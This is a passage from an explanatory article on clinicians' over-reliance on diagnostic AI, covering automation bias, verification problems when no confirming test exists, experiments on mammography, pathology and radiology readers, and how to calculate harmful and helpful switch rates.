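# Clinicians' over-reliance on diagnostic AI when no test can confirm its answer

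## What over-reliance is, and when an AI's error cannot be checked

Diagnostic AI is software that examines a medical image, a recording or a patient's record and produces marks on a scan, a suggested diagnosis or a written report for a clinician to check. AHRQ, the US federal agency for research on healthcare quality, describes the clinician as the "final filter", who accepts, rejects or revises the software's output. This check is useful only if the clinician catches the software's errors, and a hospital can judge whether clinicians do so only if someone later finds out what the errors were.

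Suppose a man with a cough has a chest X-ray, and the shadow of his heart partly hides a small tumour. A diagnostic program marks the X-ray as clear. The radiologist then sees nothing wrong and signs a normal report, and the man's doctor orders no further tests. Nothing in the hospital's files distinguishes this X-ray from the normal ones. The mistake may come to light in two years, perhaps at another hospital, or never. The files also don't show whether the radiologist would have found the tumour without the program.

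### The basic terms

Automation bias is the tendency to accept a machine's output in place of one's own search and judgment. The term is older than today's AI and comes from research on automated tools in fields such as aviation. *Michael is better than Mehmet*, a paper on hiring software, quotes the definition by Mosier and colleagues, in which automated cues become "a heuristic replacement for vigilant information seeking and processing". AHRQ distinguishes automation bias from automation complacency, which is poor monitoring of a system that rarely fails, and from confirmation bias, which leads clinicians to favour what they already believe.

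Mosier and colleagues' definition also names the two errors that result from over-reliance. An omission error is missing something because the AI did not point it out, and a commission error is acting on something wrong that the AI reported. *Can artificial intelligence pass the Fellowship of the Royal College of Radiologists* reproduces a real X-ray that could have led to each. The program labeled a pelvis with Paget's disease, a bone disorder, "normal", and it drew a box around a nonexistent fracture in a child's healthy shoulder. A doctor who missed the disease because of the program would make an omission error, and one who put the child's arm in a sling would make a commission error. A miss caused by the program counts as an omission error whether the program prints "clear" or leaves the image unmarked.

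Over-reliance means following the AI when it is wrong, and under-reliance means rejecting or ignoring it when it is right, as when a radiologist dismisses a correctly marked lung nodule as a blood vessel. Many writers use "automation bias" and "over-reliance" as near synonyms. So does the EU's AI Act, which describes automation bias as a tendency of "automatically relying or over-relying" on a system's output (European Commission, *Article 14*). Distinguishing the two is useful because a tendency to rely on the AI does no damage when the AI is right. Raees and Papangelis (2026), in *From Trust to Appropriate Reliance*, similarly distinguish trust, an attitude, from reliance, behaviour that an observer can record. For example, a clinician at the end of a long shift may follow a program despite distrusting it.

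Sensitivity is the share of ill patients whom a test, program or clinician calls ill, and specificity is the share of healthy patients called healthy. The invented counts below are for a program that reads the scans of 1,000 patients, 100 of whom are ill.

| | Patient is ill | Patient is healthy | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI marks the scan abnormal | 90 | 45 | 135 |
| AI marks the scan clear | 10 | 855 | 865 |
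| Total | 100 | 900 | 1,000 |

Sensitivity here is 90 out of 100, or 90%, and specificity is 855 out of 900, or 95%. The 10 ill patients with a clear scan are false negatives, and the 45 healthy patients with an abnormal one are false positives. A clinician can over-rely only in those 55 cases and under-rely only in the other 945. In the second row, 855 of the 865 "clear" answers are right, which is almost 99%. A radiologist will therefore find the program's "clear" answers dependable in daily use, even though it misses one ill patient in ten.

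The word "calibration" has two meanings in this field. Probability calibration is the match between the AI's stated probabilities and how often the condition is present. For example, a program should be correct in about 70% of the cases to which it assigns 70% confidence (Gitau, 2026, *What Does It Mean for a Medical AI System to Be Right?*). Trust calibration is the match between how much a clinician relies on the AI and how often the AI is right in that kind of case. *MDEF-AI*, a framework for evaluating decision support, describes it as clinician confidence that matches a system's reliability.

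A program's probabilities can be well calibrated when a clinician's trust in it is not, and the reverse can also happen. A clinician may ignore perfectly calibrated probabilities and accept every answer alike. Or a program may be badly overconfident, but a clinician who has learned that its "99%" answers are right only four times in five may check them accordingly. Trust also has to match the program's accuracy in each kind of case. If a program reads adults' X-rays well and children's poorly, a doctor who relies on it equally for both has poor trust calibration, even if that level of reliance looks sensible on average. Measuring either kind of calibration requires knowing how often the AI was right, which is often unknown.

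### What could expose an error

Every number in the table can be calculated only if someone knows which patients are ill. A confirmatory test is a later, more reliable test, such as a biopsy, that shows whether a diagnosis was right. The broader term "reference standard" covers whatever a study treats as the correct diagnosis, whether that comes from a test, a period of follow-up or an expert's opinion. Diagnostic aids can be classified into five situations, according to what would contradict a wrong answer and in which patients that happens in ordinary care.

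In the most favourable situation, a test can settle every case. An electrocardiogram (ECG) records the heart's electrical activity, and a program can search it for signs that the heart pumps weakly. An ultrasound of the heart shows the pumping itself. It is painless and involves no radiation, so a hospital could offer it to everyone whose ECG the program had read, whatever the program's answer, and fill in all four cells of the table. Sometimes routine records already contain the outcomes. *When evaluation becomes intervention in clinical AI* (Abou Mrad, Conti and colleagues, 2026) cites a surgical risk calculator that the American College of Surgeons built from 1,414,006 patients, whose records already showed who had died or suffered a complication. But if cardiologists order the ultrasound only when the program raises an alarm, the ECG program is in the same position as a screening test,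 even though the hospital could check every case.

In screening, usually only patients with a positive result receive the confirmatory test. Giving that test to only some patients is called partial verification. Cronin and Vickers (2008), in *Statistical methods to correct for verification bias in diagnostic studies are inadequate*, give the example of prostate cancer. Doctors recommend a biopsy only to men whose blood level of prostate-specific antigen (PSA) exceeds a threshold such as 4 ng/ml. Few men below the threshold ever have a biopsy, so there is little information about them. *Adjusting for verification bias in diagnostic accuracy measures* explains that the definitive test may be too invasive or too expensive to give to a whole population.

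Partial verification leaves the top row of the table intact, at 90 and 45. In the bottom row only the total, 865, is known. Nobody knows how many of those patients have the disease, and sensitivity depends on that number. A hospital that counts only the patients it tested will find few false negatives, because it tested few of the patients the AI called negative, and so it will overestimate sensitivity. Statistical methods can correct for this, but only if some of the negatives were tested.

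Researchers sometimes use a weaker check in place of the missing test. *Diagnostic Accuracy Studies in Radiology* describes a study of lung scans for blood clots in which 131 patients had normal or nearly normal scans. Only 57 of them had the confirmatory test, an X-ray of the blood vessels called angiography. For the other 74, the investigators instead accepted the absence of any sign of a clot during follow-up. Such a study has two reference standards of unequal quality, and which one a patient gets depends partly on the result of the scan being evaluated.

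Sometimes the correct diagnosis becomes known only years later. A program and a radiologist may both find nothing on a mammogram, and eighteen months later the woman finds a lump. Radiologists can then re-examine the old images. But when patients move away or die of other causes, the hospital that read the scan never learns whether it missed a tumour. A late diagnosis is also ambiguous, because the tumour may have been invisible or absent at the time of the scan. By then, the vendor may also have replaced the version of the program that made the mistake. *Enabling earlier detection of spinal lesions in CT imaging with artificial intelligence*, a series of 37 cases, illustrates how incomplete such evidence can be. Most patients had no biopsy result, so the investigators relied on expert judgment and later scans, but 15 of the 37 cases had no later scan.

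Some diagnoses can be checked only against another expert's opinion. Gitau's example is multiple myeloma, a cancer of the plasma cells in the bone marrow. One criterion for the diagnosis is that plasma cells of a single abnormal lineage make up at least 10% of the marrow, so a specialist has to count them under a microscope. The cells vary by degrees from normal to highly abnormal, and experienced specialists classify the borderline ones differently. Gitau argues that when two specialists disagree, neither is simply wrong, because they are applying slightly different versions of a standard that nobody has fully written down. A program that scores 94% against their labels agrees with those specialists 94% of the time, but is not necessarily right 94% of the time.

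Combining more experts' opinions makes the standard steadier, but it is still opinion. Abou Mrad and colleagues report that a program that read photographs of the retina was judged against the majority decision of at least seven ophthalmologists. This gave each image one agreed answer but no way to discover that the majority had erred. Kaul and Khurshid (2026), in *Position*, write that treating human opinion as the truth also makes it hard to recognise a program that outperforms the experts, because where the program is right and they are wrong, the study records an error by the program. The problem is worse when a program is judged partly against its own answers. A commentary on *Comparison of radiological interpretation made by veterinary radiologists* objects that the study had included the AI's own reading in the vote that decided the correct answer. There are better ways to set the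 standard, but they still rely on opinion rather than a confirming test such as a biopsy.

Finally, treatment can change the outcome that would have shown whether the AI was right. *Feedback loops in intensive care unit prognostic models* (Balcarcel, Mehta and colleagues, 2025) describes a hypothetical program that warns that a patient with sepsis will have a dangerous fall in blood pressure within six hours. The doctors give fluids and hydrocortisone, and the fall does not happen. In the data, a correct warning followed by successful treatment looks the same as a false alarm, so the better the treatment works, the less accurate the program appears. The same problem arises in ordinary diagnosis. If a program marks pneumonia on an X-ray and the patient recovers on antibiotics, the recovery does not show whether the drugs cured pneumonia or the patient never had it.

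The distortion can also go in the opposite direction. Balcarcel and colleagues describe a hypothetical program that helps decide who receives ECMO, a treatment in which a machine oxygenates the blood outside the body. The hospital offers it only to patients with at least a 10% chance of survival. The program estimates 9% for a patient with lung failure who has had a stem-cell transplant, so the doctors withhold the treatment and the patient dies. The death seems to confirm the estimate. When engineers retrain the program on data full of such deaths, its estimate for the next patient of this kind falls to zero. Every patient's outcome is known, but the outcomes still cannot show whether the program was wrong.

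### Reports that contain many claims

A draft report is free text that AI writes for a clinician to edit and sign. Abou Mrad and colleagues point out that there is no single correct paragraph to compare it with, so clinicians have to check it against the evidence it describes. A draft report may also fall into several of the five situations at once.

A draft report on a chest CT scan might state that a nodule in the right lung has not grown since last year and looks benign, that the patient has mild emphysema, and that the lung arteries contain no clot. Anyone can check today whether the nodule has grown by comparing its size on the two scans. Whether it is benign may take years to settle. "Mild" is a matter of opinion, and a second radiologist might disagree. If the clinician accepts the negative finding of no clot, probably nobody will test it further. A single accuracy figure for the whole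 report would mix claims that someone has verified with claims that nobody could. It also might not count omissions, which can occur in a draft that contains no false sentences. Abou Mrad and colleagues give the example of a visit note that fails to mention that the doctor told the patient to seek emergency care if chest pain returned.

### Why an accepted false negative is the hardest error to see

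Most combinations of a wrong answer and a clinician's response leave some trace. If the program marks a healthy lung as suspicious and the radiologist agrees, the patient has a biopsy that finds nothing, and the error is recorded. If the radiologist disagrees, the disagreement is recorded. If the program misses a tumour and the radiologist spots it, further tests expose the error. But if the radiologist accepts the miss, as with the man with the cough, the tumour goes untreated and no one orders the test that would reveal the error.

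Clinicians may readily accept this kind of error. *Artificial intelligence, bias and clinical safety* describes clinicians who accept an automated system's guidance and stop looking for further evidence, an effect that is reportedly strongest when the system labels a case normal. A program's "normal" can also cover much less than a radiologist's. The program that called the pelvis with Paget's disease normal had never been trained to identify that disease, so its answer meant only that it had found none of the conditions it was built to find. A reader who treats the program's "normal" as equivalent to a radiologist's may skip part of the search.

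Whether a radiologist's signature confirms the AI's answer depends on what the radiologist would have done had the AI been wrong. In the earlier example, 10 of the 865 scans that the AI called clear came from ill patients. If one radiologist accepts all 865 answers, she catches none of those 10 errors. A colleague searches each image properly, finds 8 of the 10 missed cases and raises no false alarms. He agrees with the AI 857 times and is wrong in 2 of those cases. A manager who saw only their agreement rates, 100% for her and 99.1% for him, could easily prefer hers, although only his agreement is evidence that the AI was right.

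Even a careful radiologist who never looks at the program's answer may repeat its mistakes. Both read the same image, and a tumour behind the heart is hard for either to detect. If the developers trained the program on radiologists' labels, it may also have learned to miss what radiologists miss. Two readings that share a weakness provide less assurance than two independent ones, and the agreement rate does not show how much less. Abou Mrad and colleagues discuss this problem in programs that grade AI-written text. Where disagreement between program and clinician triggers a review, they recommend also reviewing a random sample of the agreements, because both may have made the same error.

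## How clinicians come to rely on a diagnostic aid

A radiologist who accepts a program's wrong "clear" result has usually accepted many correct ones before it. If 6 in every 1,000 women who attend breast screening have cancer, and a program misses 15% of those cancers, it leaves a cancer unmarked about once in every 1,100 mammograms, and a radiologist may read for weeks between such cases.

This experience can lead to over-reliance in several ways. Clinicians trust the AI more with each answer that seems correct, and they search less where it marks nothing. They also shift their own estimates toward its answer, and they may skip a check that would take as long as doing the whole task without the AI.

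### Trust after a run of correct answers

*Automation Bias in Mammography* (Dratsch, Chen and colleagues, 2023) describes an experiment in which 27 radiologists rated 50 mammograms on BI-RADS, the standard scale for how suspicious a mammogram looks. Each mammogram came with a suggested rating that the radiologists believed was from a new AI product, but the researchers had simulated the product. The first 10 suggestions were all correct, to make the system credible, and 12 of the next 40 were wrong.

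| Radiologists | Correct ratings when the suggestion was right | Correct ratings when the suggestion was wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Inexperienced | 79.7% | 19.8% |
| Moderately experienced | 81.3% | 24.8% |
| Very experienced | 82.3% | 45.5% |

Experience made almost no difference when the suggestion was correct, but when it was wrong, the most experienced radiologists did more than twice as well as the least experienced. Even so, they misread over half of those mammograms. The radiologists had a suggestion for every reading in both columns, so the drop in accuracy combines the harm of bad advice with the loss of good advice. They also all saw the same 10 correct suggestions at the start, so the experiment cannot show how much those suggestions contributed to the drop.

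In *Augmentation or erosion?*, a review of how AI affects clinical reasoning, Sánchez (2026) adds that 12 errors in 40 is far more than a program in clinical use would make, and that no patient's care depended on the answers. The effect in practice could therefore be smaller, but it could also be larger, because a reader who meets an error every few cases has more reason to become suspicious than one who meets an error every few weeks.

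*Mammogram Interpretation and AI Automation Bias* (Hall, 2026) quotes an editorial in which the Viennese radiologist Paola Clauser warns that even experienced colleagues who are used to a program performing well might overlook a change in its performance after an update to the software or the mammography machine.

In *Doctors vs. Algorithms*, Vinas, Blanco and Matute (2026) gave 105 doctors a chance to notice that an AI was wrong by seeing what happened to their patients. The task involved treatment rather than diagnosis. Each doctor dealt with 60 fictitious patients who had an invented disease. An AI had supposedly labeled half of them as highly sensitive to a new drug and the other half as having low sensitivity. For each patient, the doctor saw the label, decided whether to give the drug and immediately learned whether the patient had recovered. The labels were worthless, because in both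 groups 70% of patients recovered with the drug and 20% without it.

The doctors nevertheless gave the drug to 89% of the "highly sensitive" patients and only 56% of the others. Afterwards they rated its effectiveness at 69.5 out of 100 for the first group and 51 for the second. The correct rating for both was 50. In a second experiment, with 118 other doctors, the drug had no effect, and 70% of patients recovered with or without it. The doctors still gave it to 78% of the "highly sensitive" patients and 37% of the others, and rated its effectiveness at 67.6 for the first group and 47.2 for the second.

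Part of the explanation is that the labels influenced what the doctors saw. To find out whether a drug works, a doctor has to compare treated patients with untreated ones. In the first experiment, the average doctor treated about 27 of the 30 "highly sensitive" patients, which left about three for comparison. Partial verification causes a similar problem in screening, where the AI's answer determines which patients have the test that could contradict it. But a shortage of untreated patients cannot be the whole explanation, because in the second experiment the doctors left about 19 of the 30 "low sensitivity" patients untreated and still thought the drug helped such patients.

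The task was artificial. Vinas and colleagues recruited the doctors online, gave them no information about the patients except the label, and did not tell them whether anyone had tested the AI. In practice, a doctor would have a medical history and other results to compare with the label. In the first experiment, neither the doctors' general attitude to AI nor their rating of this AI's reliability had a significant effect on how often they gave the drug. That finding is still useful to anyone who plans to survey staff about their trust in a program.

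### Less searching where the AI marks nothing

The most direct evidence on how readers search an image comes from *Automation bias in action* (Taib, Partridge and colleagues, 2026). Ten readers from the UK's NHS Breast Screening Programme, with a median of 14 years' experience, read the same 60 mammograms twice while cameras tracked their eyes. They read first without AI and then, six weeks later, with a commercial program made by Lunit, which outlined any region it scored at 10 or more out of 100 for suspicion. Pathology results or three years of follow-up had established which women had cancer.

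The researchers deliberately chose many cases that the program got wrong. Of the 40 women with cancer, it marked the cancer in 26 and missed it in 14. Of the 20 healthy women, it raised a false alarm in 14 and marked nothing in 6. The table shows what happened in the cases the program got wrong. A fixation is a pause of the eye on one spot.

| | Without AI | With AI |
|---|---|---|
| Cancers the AI missed: median sensitivity | 71% | 39% |
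| Cancers the AI missed: fixations per second | 0.47 | 0.44 |
| Healthy women the AI marked: specificity | 21% | 39% |
| Healthy women the AI marked: length of a fixation | 0.56 s | 0.54 s |

(The news report AuntMinnie's *Incorrect AI suggestions influence reader performance on mammography* attributes the shorter fixations to the missed cancers. The researchers' own abstract attributes them to the false alarms, and so does a comment by Taib that Hall quotes.)

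Taib and colleagues conclude that readers searched less when the AI failed to mark the right area, and so overlooked cancers. The eye tracking only partly supports this, because the rate of fixations fell by about 6% while sensitivity fell by almost half. Some readers may have looked straight at a tumour and dismissed it because the program had not marked it. That would be a change in judgment more than in search, so reminding readers to look everywhere would not prevent it.

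When the AI raised false alarms, readers surprisingly did better with it than without it. These mammograms were difficult, and without AI the readers wrongly recalled about four in five of the healthy women. With AI they recalled fewer, even though the program had marked something on every image. The scores on the marks may explain this. AuntMinnie reproduces one healthy woman's mammogram on which the program drew three marks, with scores of 35, 35 and 10. Six of the ten readers had marked something suspicious on it without AI, and only two did so with AI. A mark with a score of 10 or 35 can reassure a reader who was already worried about that spot. If that happened here, the readers were following the program in both kinds of case rather than resisting its false alarms, and following it happened to help with the healthy women.

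In both kinds of case, the readers recalled fewer women in the second round. Because all ten read without AI first, any other change between the rounds is mixed up with the effect of the AI. Readers who felt they had recalled too many women the first time might have become stricter about whom they recalled, which would lower sensitivity and raise specificity even without AI. The eye tracking is some evidence against this, since the readers' gaze changed only where the AI was wrong, and a general change in strictness or effort should have affected the other cases too. Having half of the readers start with the AI would have largely avoided this problem.

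An earlier experiment, *Reader bias in breast cancer screening related to cancer prevalence* (Al-Bazzaz, Janicijevic and Strand, 2024), shows how much the mix of cases can affect radiologists' decisions. It used another Lunit program, the same reading order and the same six-week gap, and half of its 758 women had cancer. When radiologists had originally read these mammograms in ordinary screening, sensitivity was 61% and specificity 98%. In the experiment without AI, sensitivity was 81% and specificity 67%. The researchers suggest that the readers gradually realised how common cancer was in the test set and became readier to recall women. With AI, sensitivity was 75% and specificity 86%, closer to the figures from ordinary screening, for which the researchers had set the program's threshold.

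Most of this shift came from radiologists withdrawing suspicions. With AI they withdrew 168 and added only 6. Of those withdrawn, 57 concerned women who had cancer. Radiologists gave up subtle signs, such as a slight distortion of the breast tissue, more readily than clear ones such as calcifications. Withdrawn suspicions could also explain some of the fall that Taib and colleagues measured. Two-thirds of the women in their test set had cancer, and seeing so many suspicious images may have made readers more willing than usual to recall women in the first round. A program built for ordinary screening may then have made them less willing.

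Taib's experiment is therefore good evidence that readers find fewer of the cancers that this program misses, but it does not reliably show how many cancers a screening service would lose. In the invented service above, 60 of 10,000 women would have cancer, and the program would miss 9 of them. If readers found 39% of those 9 instead of 71%, the service would lose about three more cancers. Any extra cancers that readers found among the 51 the program marked would offset that loss.

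The percentages might also be different in practice. Jeremy Wolfe, a Harvard researcher who studies visual search, notes in an editorial quoted by Diagnostic Imaging (2025) that people miss more targets when targets are rare, and that only about 0.4% of women in a North American screening population have the disease. Unaided readers would then find fewer than 71% of these cancers, so their detection rate would have less room to fall. On the other hand, Hall reports that Taib's readers had little experience of working with AI, so they had not seen the months of apparently faultless answers that could make a reader less careful.

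### Earlier computer-aided detection

Over-reliance on diagnostic programs is older than today's AI. Radiologists were already using computer-aided detection (CAD), which marks suspicious spots on mammograms. In *Effects of incorrect computer-aided detection (CAD) output on human decision-making in mammography*, Alberdi, Povyakalo and colleagues (2004) showed 60 sets of mammograms, 30 of them with cancer, to 20 readers who could see a CAD program's marks and 19 others who could not. The program had failed on half of the cancers, an unusually large share. The readers with CAD had lower sensitivity, and the gap was widest for the cancers that the program had failed to mark.

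The two groups were different people, so reading order could not have caused the difference, but the second group may have been better readers. Taib's experiment has the opposite weakness, because the same people read in a fixed order and that order could have affected the result. The agreement between the two experiments is more convincing than either result alone. *The message matters*, a paper on searching for rare cancers, cites several laboratory experiments with the same pattern, in which a correct mark reduces misses, but people miss a cancer the program fails to mark more often than they would with no program.

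In *How to Discriminate between Computer-Aided and Computer-Hindered Decisions*, Povyakalo, Alberdi and Strigini (2013) examined which readers CAD helped and which it hindered. They reanalysed a study in which 50 readers had interpreted 180 mammograms both with and without CAD. For the 44 readers who were less good at telling cancers from healthy cases, CAD raised sensitivity by 1.6 percentage points on the easier cancers, most of which the program had marked. For the six best readers, sensitivity on the difficult cancers fell by 14.5 points. Six readers are a small group, but the result makes sense. The best readers find cancers that the program and most colleagues miss, so their sensitivity would fall most if they searched less.

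CAD spread widely in the United States, where insurers paid for its use. Pesapane, in *What should we teach radiology residents now that the algorithm reads too?*, recalls that later studies of hundreds of thousands of women did not find the expected benefit. He blames the way radiologists read alongside the programs and the way hospitals evaluated and introduced them. Small gains for many readers and larger losses for a few could produce this result, but so could the programs' marks not being accurate enough.

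Today's programs are better, and directing a radiologist's attention can help. Gommers, Verboom and colleagues (2025), in *Influence of AI Decision Support on Radiologists' Performance and Visual Search*, tracked the eyes of 12 radiologists who read mammograms from 150 women, half of whom had cancer. The radiologists detected cancer more accurately with AI, and their reading time did not measurably change, according to the Radiological Society of North America's *AI Helps Radiologists Spot More Lesions in Mammograms*. With AI, they spent longer on the regions that contained real lesions and, according to AuntMinnie's *AI helps radiologists focus on lesions more than entire breast on mammo*, less on the rest of the breast. Gommers suggests that low AI scores reassured the radiologists and let them move faster through clearly normal cases.

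This is probably the same behaviour that Taib and colleagues recorded. In both experiments, participants focused on what the program marked, which helps when the program marks the cancer and does harm when it does not. The balance of help and harm is what matters to patients, and the best evidence on it comes from a Swedish trial, reviewed by Sánchez, that randomly assigned 105,934 women to AI-supported or standard reading. AI-supported reading found 6.4 cancers per 1,000 women, compared with 5.0 for standard reading.

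The trial also counted interval cancers, which are found between screening rounds and so include tumours that both the program and the radiologist missed. There were 1.55 per 1,000 women with AI and 1.76 without, a difference that could be due to chance. If over-reliance delayed diagnosis for some of these women, the AI's help in other cases at least made up for it. This may not hold at a hospital with a weaker program or different patients.

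### The AI's answer as an anchor

Many diagnostic tasks end in a number, such as a measurement or a probability. The risk in these tasks is anchoring, where people shift their own estimate toward a figure they have just seen. Rosbach, Ammeling and colleagues (2026), in *Stuck on Suggestions*, studied this with 28 pathology experts, who estimated the percentage of tumour cells in a tissue image. The estimate matters because a genetic test of the tumour may be unreliable if the sample contains too low a percentage of tumour cells. The threshold for one common method is 25%.

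The experts judged 20 images alone and, two weeks later, again with a real AI program that was very accurate on about half of them. In each round, half of the images had a ten-second time limit. The AI helped on average, reducing the typical error from 13.6 to 11.7 percentage points without the limit and from 15.3 to 12.2 with the limit.

But in 38 of the 560 readings with AI (about 7%), an expert whose unaided estimate was on the correct side of the 25% threshold followed a wrong AI estimate to the other side. This change from right to wrong is a harmful switch. The AI prompted the opposite change in only 29 readings. An aid can thus reduce the average error and still do more harm than good at the threshold that determines a decision. The 7% also understates how easily wrong AI estimates misled the experts, because the 560 readings include many in which the AI was right.

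Rosbach and colleagues then calculated how much each source had contributed to the final estimates. The expert's own earlier judgment had a weight of 0.55 and the AI's estimate 0.44. On those weights alone, an expert whose own estimate was 20% would move to about 29% after seeing an AI estimate of 40%, which crosses the threshold. Giving the AI almost half of the weight is sensible if it is about as accurate as the expert. But the experts also moved toward its inaccurate estimates, although less strongly.

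Harmful switches were no more frequent under time pressure, with 19 with the time limit and 19 without it. But the average error in those readings rose from 19.4 to 27.8 percentage points, and the AI's weight in all readings rose from 0.41 to 0.48. With so few switches, the experiment could easily have missed a change in their frequency. A ten-second countdown is also a poor imitation of a heavy workload, in which a pathologist can hurry through one case and spend longer on another.

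Clinicians may respond similarly to advice from AI and from people. Sánchez describes an experiment in which doctors received the same wrong advice, attributed to either an AI or a human expert, and their accuracy fell to a similar extent in both cases. Replacing an AI's suggestion with a colleague's is therefore unlikely to eliminate a hospital's problem with clinicians following wrong advice.

### When a check takes as long as the task

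A clinician can check a mark by looking at one place, but to confirm that an unmarked image is normal, she has to search all of it, as she would without the program. AuntMinnie reports that Taib's readers took a median of 25 seconds over mammograms with no marks and 34 seconds over those with four or more. Marks therefore add reading time, and unmarked images save time mainly if the reader searches them less. Taib and colleagues advise vendors to reduce misses without adding marks, but lowering the threshold of any given program reduces misses only by adding marks.

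A single mark on a scan is easy to check only if the reader can interpret the anatomy it points to. *Automation bias in AI-assisted detection of cerebral aneurysms* describes nine readers who looked for aneurysms, bulges in the arteries of the brain, on 20 scans. On some of the scans, an AI program had marked a harmless variation in the shape of an artery. Inexperienced readers rated these scans as unremarkable in 19 of 30 readings without AI, but in only 7 of 30 with the false marks. Very experienced readers did so in 19 of 30 readings both times.

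Sánchez extends this idea to programs that suggest a diagnosis in words. Checking such a suggestion takes much the same reasoning as reaching a diagnosis independently, so a doctor may be unable to tell whether to accept or reject it. The hypothesis is untested, but it would fit a trial in which 50 doctors worked through difficult written cases. Doctors with access to GPT-4, a language model, scored 76%, those without it scored 74%, and GPT-4 alone scored 92%. The doctors with access cannot have simply copied its answers, or they would have scored much higher. The trial's researchers suggest that some may have written poor prompts or dismissed correct suggestions that contradicted their first impression, but they did not test either explanation.

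### Giving the AI too little weight

In one large experiment, radiologists neglected the AI more than they deferred to it. Agarwal, Moehring and colleagues (2026), in *Combining Human Expertise with Artificial Intelligence*, recruited 227 radiologists to read chest X-rays, with or without an AI's probabilities and with or without the patient's clinical history. The AI was more accurate than 78% of the radiologists, but seeing its probabilities did not improve their accuracy on average. Seeing the clinical history improved it slightly. The study measured accuracy as agreement with the combined opinion of five experienced chest radiologists, because most of the conditions have no definitive test.

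The radiologists moved their estimates toward the AI's answers, and only 16% of those who answered a survey at the end thought it inaccurate. On average, the AI brought no benefit because gains and losses cancelled out. It helped radiologists when it gave a probability close to zero, but worsened their performance when its probability was in the middle of the range. It also helped those who were unsure, while those already confident that a condition was absent performed worse with it.

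Agarwal and colleagues attribute this pattern to two mistakes. First, the radiologists gave the AI's evidence too little weight. On a scale where 1 means taking evidence at full value, they gave their own reading 0.88 and the AI's 0.26. Second, they treated the AI's reading as independent of their own, although both were based on the same X-ray and partly on the same shadows.

A hypothetical case shows how the two mistakes combine. Suppose that 10% of patients have a certain condition. A radiologist sees a faint shadow and puts the probability at 30%. The AI gives 40% based on the same shadow. If the AI has no information that she lacks, its answer should hardly change hers. With the weights that Agarwal and colleagues estimated, she moves to about 43%, higher than either starting figure. She has counted the shadow twice, even though she gave the AI's answer only about a quarter of its full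 weight. If the AI had instead put the probability close to zero, the same low weight would have kept her from lowering her estimate far enough. The same habits can therefore lead a radiologist to rely too much on the AI when its answer is uncertain and too little when it is confident.

Experience does not reliably prevent either error. It reduced the influence of wrong suggestions in the experiments by Dratsch and Rosbach, and it removed the effect of false marks in the aneurysm study. But Taib's readers, who had a median of 14 years' experience, still missed most of the cancers that the program missed. AuntMinnieEurope's *AI can mislead radiologists* describes a test with deliberately manipulated AI output in which senior radiologists made a biased decision in about one case in six, even with an explanation of the AI's answer on the screen. Experience seems to help most when there is something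 specific to judge, such as a marked artery, and less when the program has marked nothing.

In Agarwal's experiment, radiologists who had a realistic idea of their own accuracy gained more from the AI. That is plausible, since a clinician choosing between her own answer and the AI's needs to know how often each is right. Neither experience nor unaided accuracy predicted which radiologists would benefit.

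The errors that clinicians hear about may also make them too sceptical of an AI's alarms and too trusting when it reports nothing. False alarms are easy to notice. Sánchez cites a sepsis warning program, in use at hundreds of US hospitals, that missed two-thirds of sepsis cases and whose alerts were false about 88% of the time. A doctor who dismissed every alert would be right almost nine times in ten, but would also dismiss the true ones. Missed cases are harder to connect with the program because no alert preceded them. Similarly, in screening, further tests expose a radiologist's false alarms but seldom the cancers that she and the program both missed.

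## Measuring how often clinicians follow wrong advice

In routine care, a clinician's agreement with the AI leaves the same record whether the AI was right or wrong. Researchers can tell the two cases apart in an experiment by choosing patients whose diagnosis they already know. They also have to find out what each clinician would have decided without the AI, which is harder.

### Harmful and helpful switches

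Suppose clinicians make 1,000 readings alone and then repeat them with an AI that is wrong on 200. The table shows invented results.

| | Readings | Right alone | Right with AI |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI is right | 800 | 600 | 700 |
| AI is wrong | 200 | 140 | 105 |
| Total | 1,000 | 740 | 805 |

The harmful switch rate is the share of correct unaided readings that become wrong after wrong advice. Here, the AI was wrong in 200 readings. Clinicians had answered 140 of these correctly unaided, and they switched to a wrong answer in 45, a harmful switch rate of 32%. Only 10 of the other 60 answers changed from wrong to right. Accuracy across all readings still rose from 74% to 80.5% with the AI, so overall accuracy alone does not reveal these harmful switches.

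The helpful switch rate is the share of wrong unaided readings that clinicians correct after receiving correct advice. In the cases where the AI was right, clinicians made 200 errors without it and 100 with it. If they changed no correct answers to wrong ones in those cases, the helpful switch rate is 50%.

Schemmer and colleagues call the helpful switch rate "relative AI reliance" and one minus the harmful switch rate "relative self-reliance", which is 68% in this example. *How Performance Pressure Influences AI-Assisted Decision Making* (2024) reproduces their formulas.

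The gain in overall accuracy depends on how often the AI is wrong. In this example, correct advice adds 12.5 correct answers per 100 readings that receive it, and wrong advice removes 17.5 per 100. If the AI is wrong in a share *p* of readings, accuracy changes by 12.5 × (1 − *p*) − 17.5 × *p* percentage points. Accuracy rises by 11 points if the AI is wrong in 5% of readings and falls by 2.5 points if it is wrong in half. The gain disappears when *p* is 12.5 ÷ 30, or about 42%.

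This break-even point assumes that clinicians would keep switching at the same rates, although they would probably trust an AI less if it was wrong two times in five. It also counts a missed cancer and a false alarm as equally bad. If a study reports the switch rates separately for each kind of error, a hospital can decide how much weight to give each one.

Studies often leave out the numbers needed to calculate the harmful switch rate. *AI assistance for fetal ultrasound interpretation in a multi-reader study* reports that readers followed 70% of a program's false negatives and about three-quarters of its false positives, but some of those readers would have made the same mistake alone. In the invented example, the AI was wrong in 200 readings. Clinicians using it were wrong in 95 of those readings, but in 50 of the 95 they had also been wrong without it.

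In *Evaluation of large language models for diagnostic impression generation*, radiologists using a language model changed their diagnosis in 128 of 500 brain MRI cases, 104 times for the better and 24 times for the worse. They had been right without the model in 386 cases, so 6% of their correct diagnoses turned wrong. But if the model was wrong in 50 of those 386 cases, and all 24 harmful changes were among those 50, the harmful switch rate (the share of the 50 in which radiologists dropped a correct diagnosis for a wrong one) would be 48%.

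### A real set of switches

*Artificial Intelligence‐assisted Endoscopy and Examiner Confidence* (Roser, Meinikheim and colleagues, 2025) reports all the counts needed to calculate how often clinicians follow wrong advice. In the study, 22 endoscopists looked for cancerous or precancerous tissue in videos of Barrett's esophagus, a condition in which the lining of the gullet changes. Pathologists had confirmed the diagnosis in every case, and the wrong advice came from the AI's actual errors rather than errors planted by the researchers.

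| Endoscopist alone | AI | Readings | Changed with AI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Right | Right | 640 | 11 turned wrong |
| Wrong | Right | 240 | 86 turned right |
| Right | Wrong | 70 | 20 turned wrong |
| Wrong | Wrong | 84 | 5 turned right |

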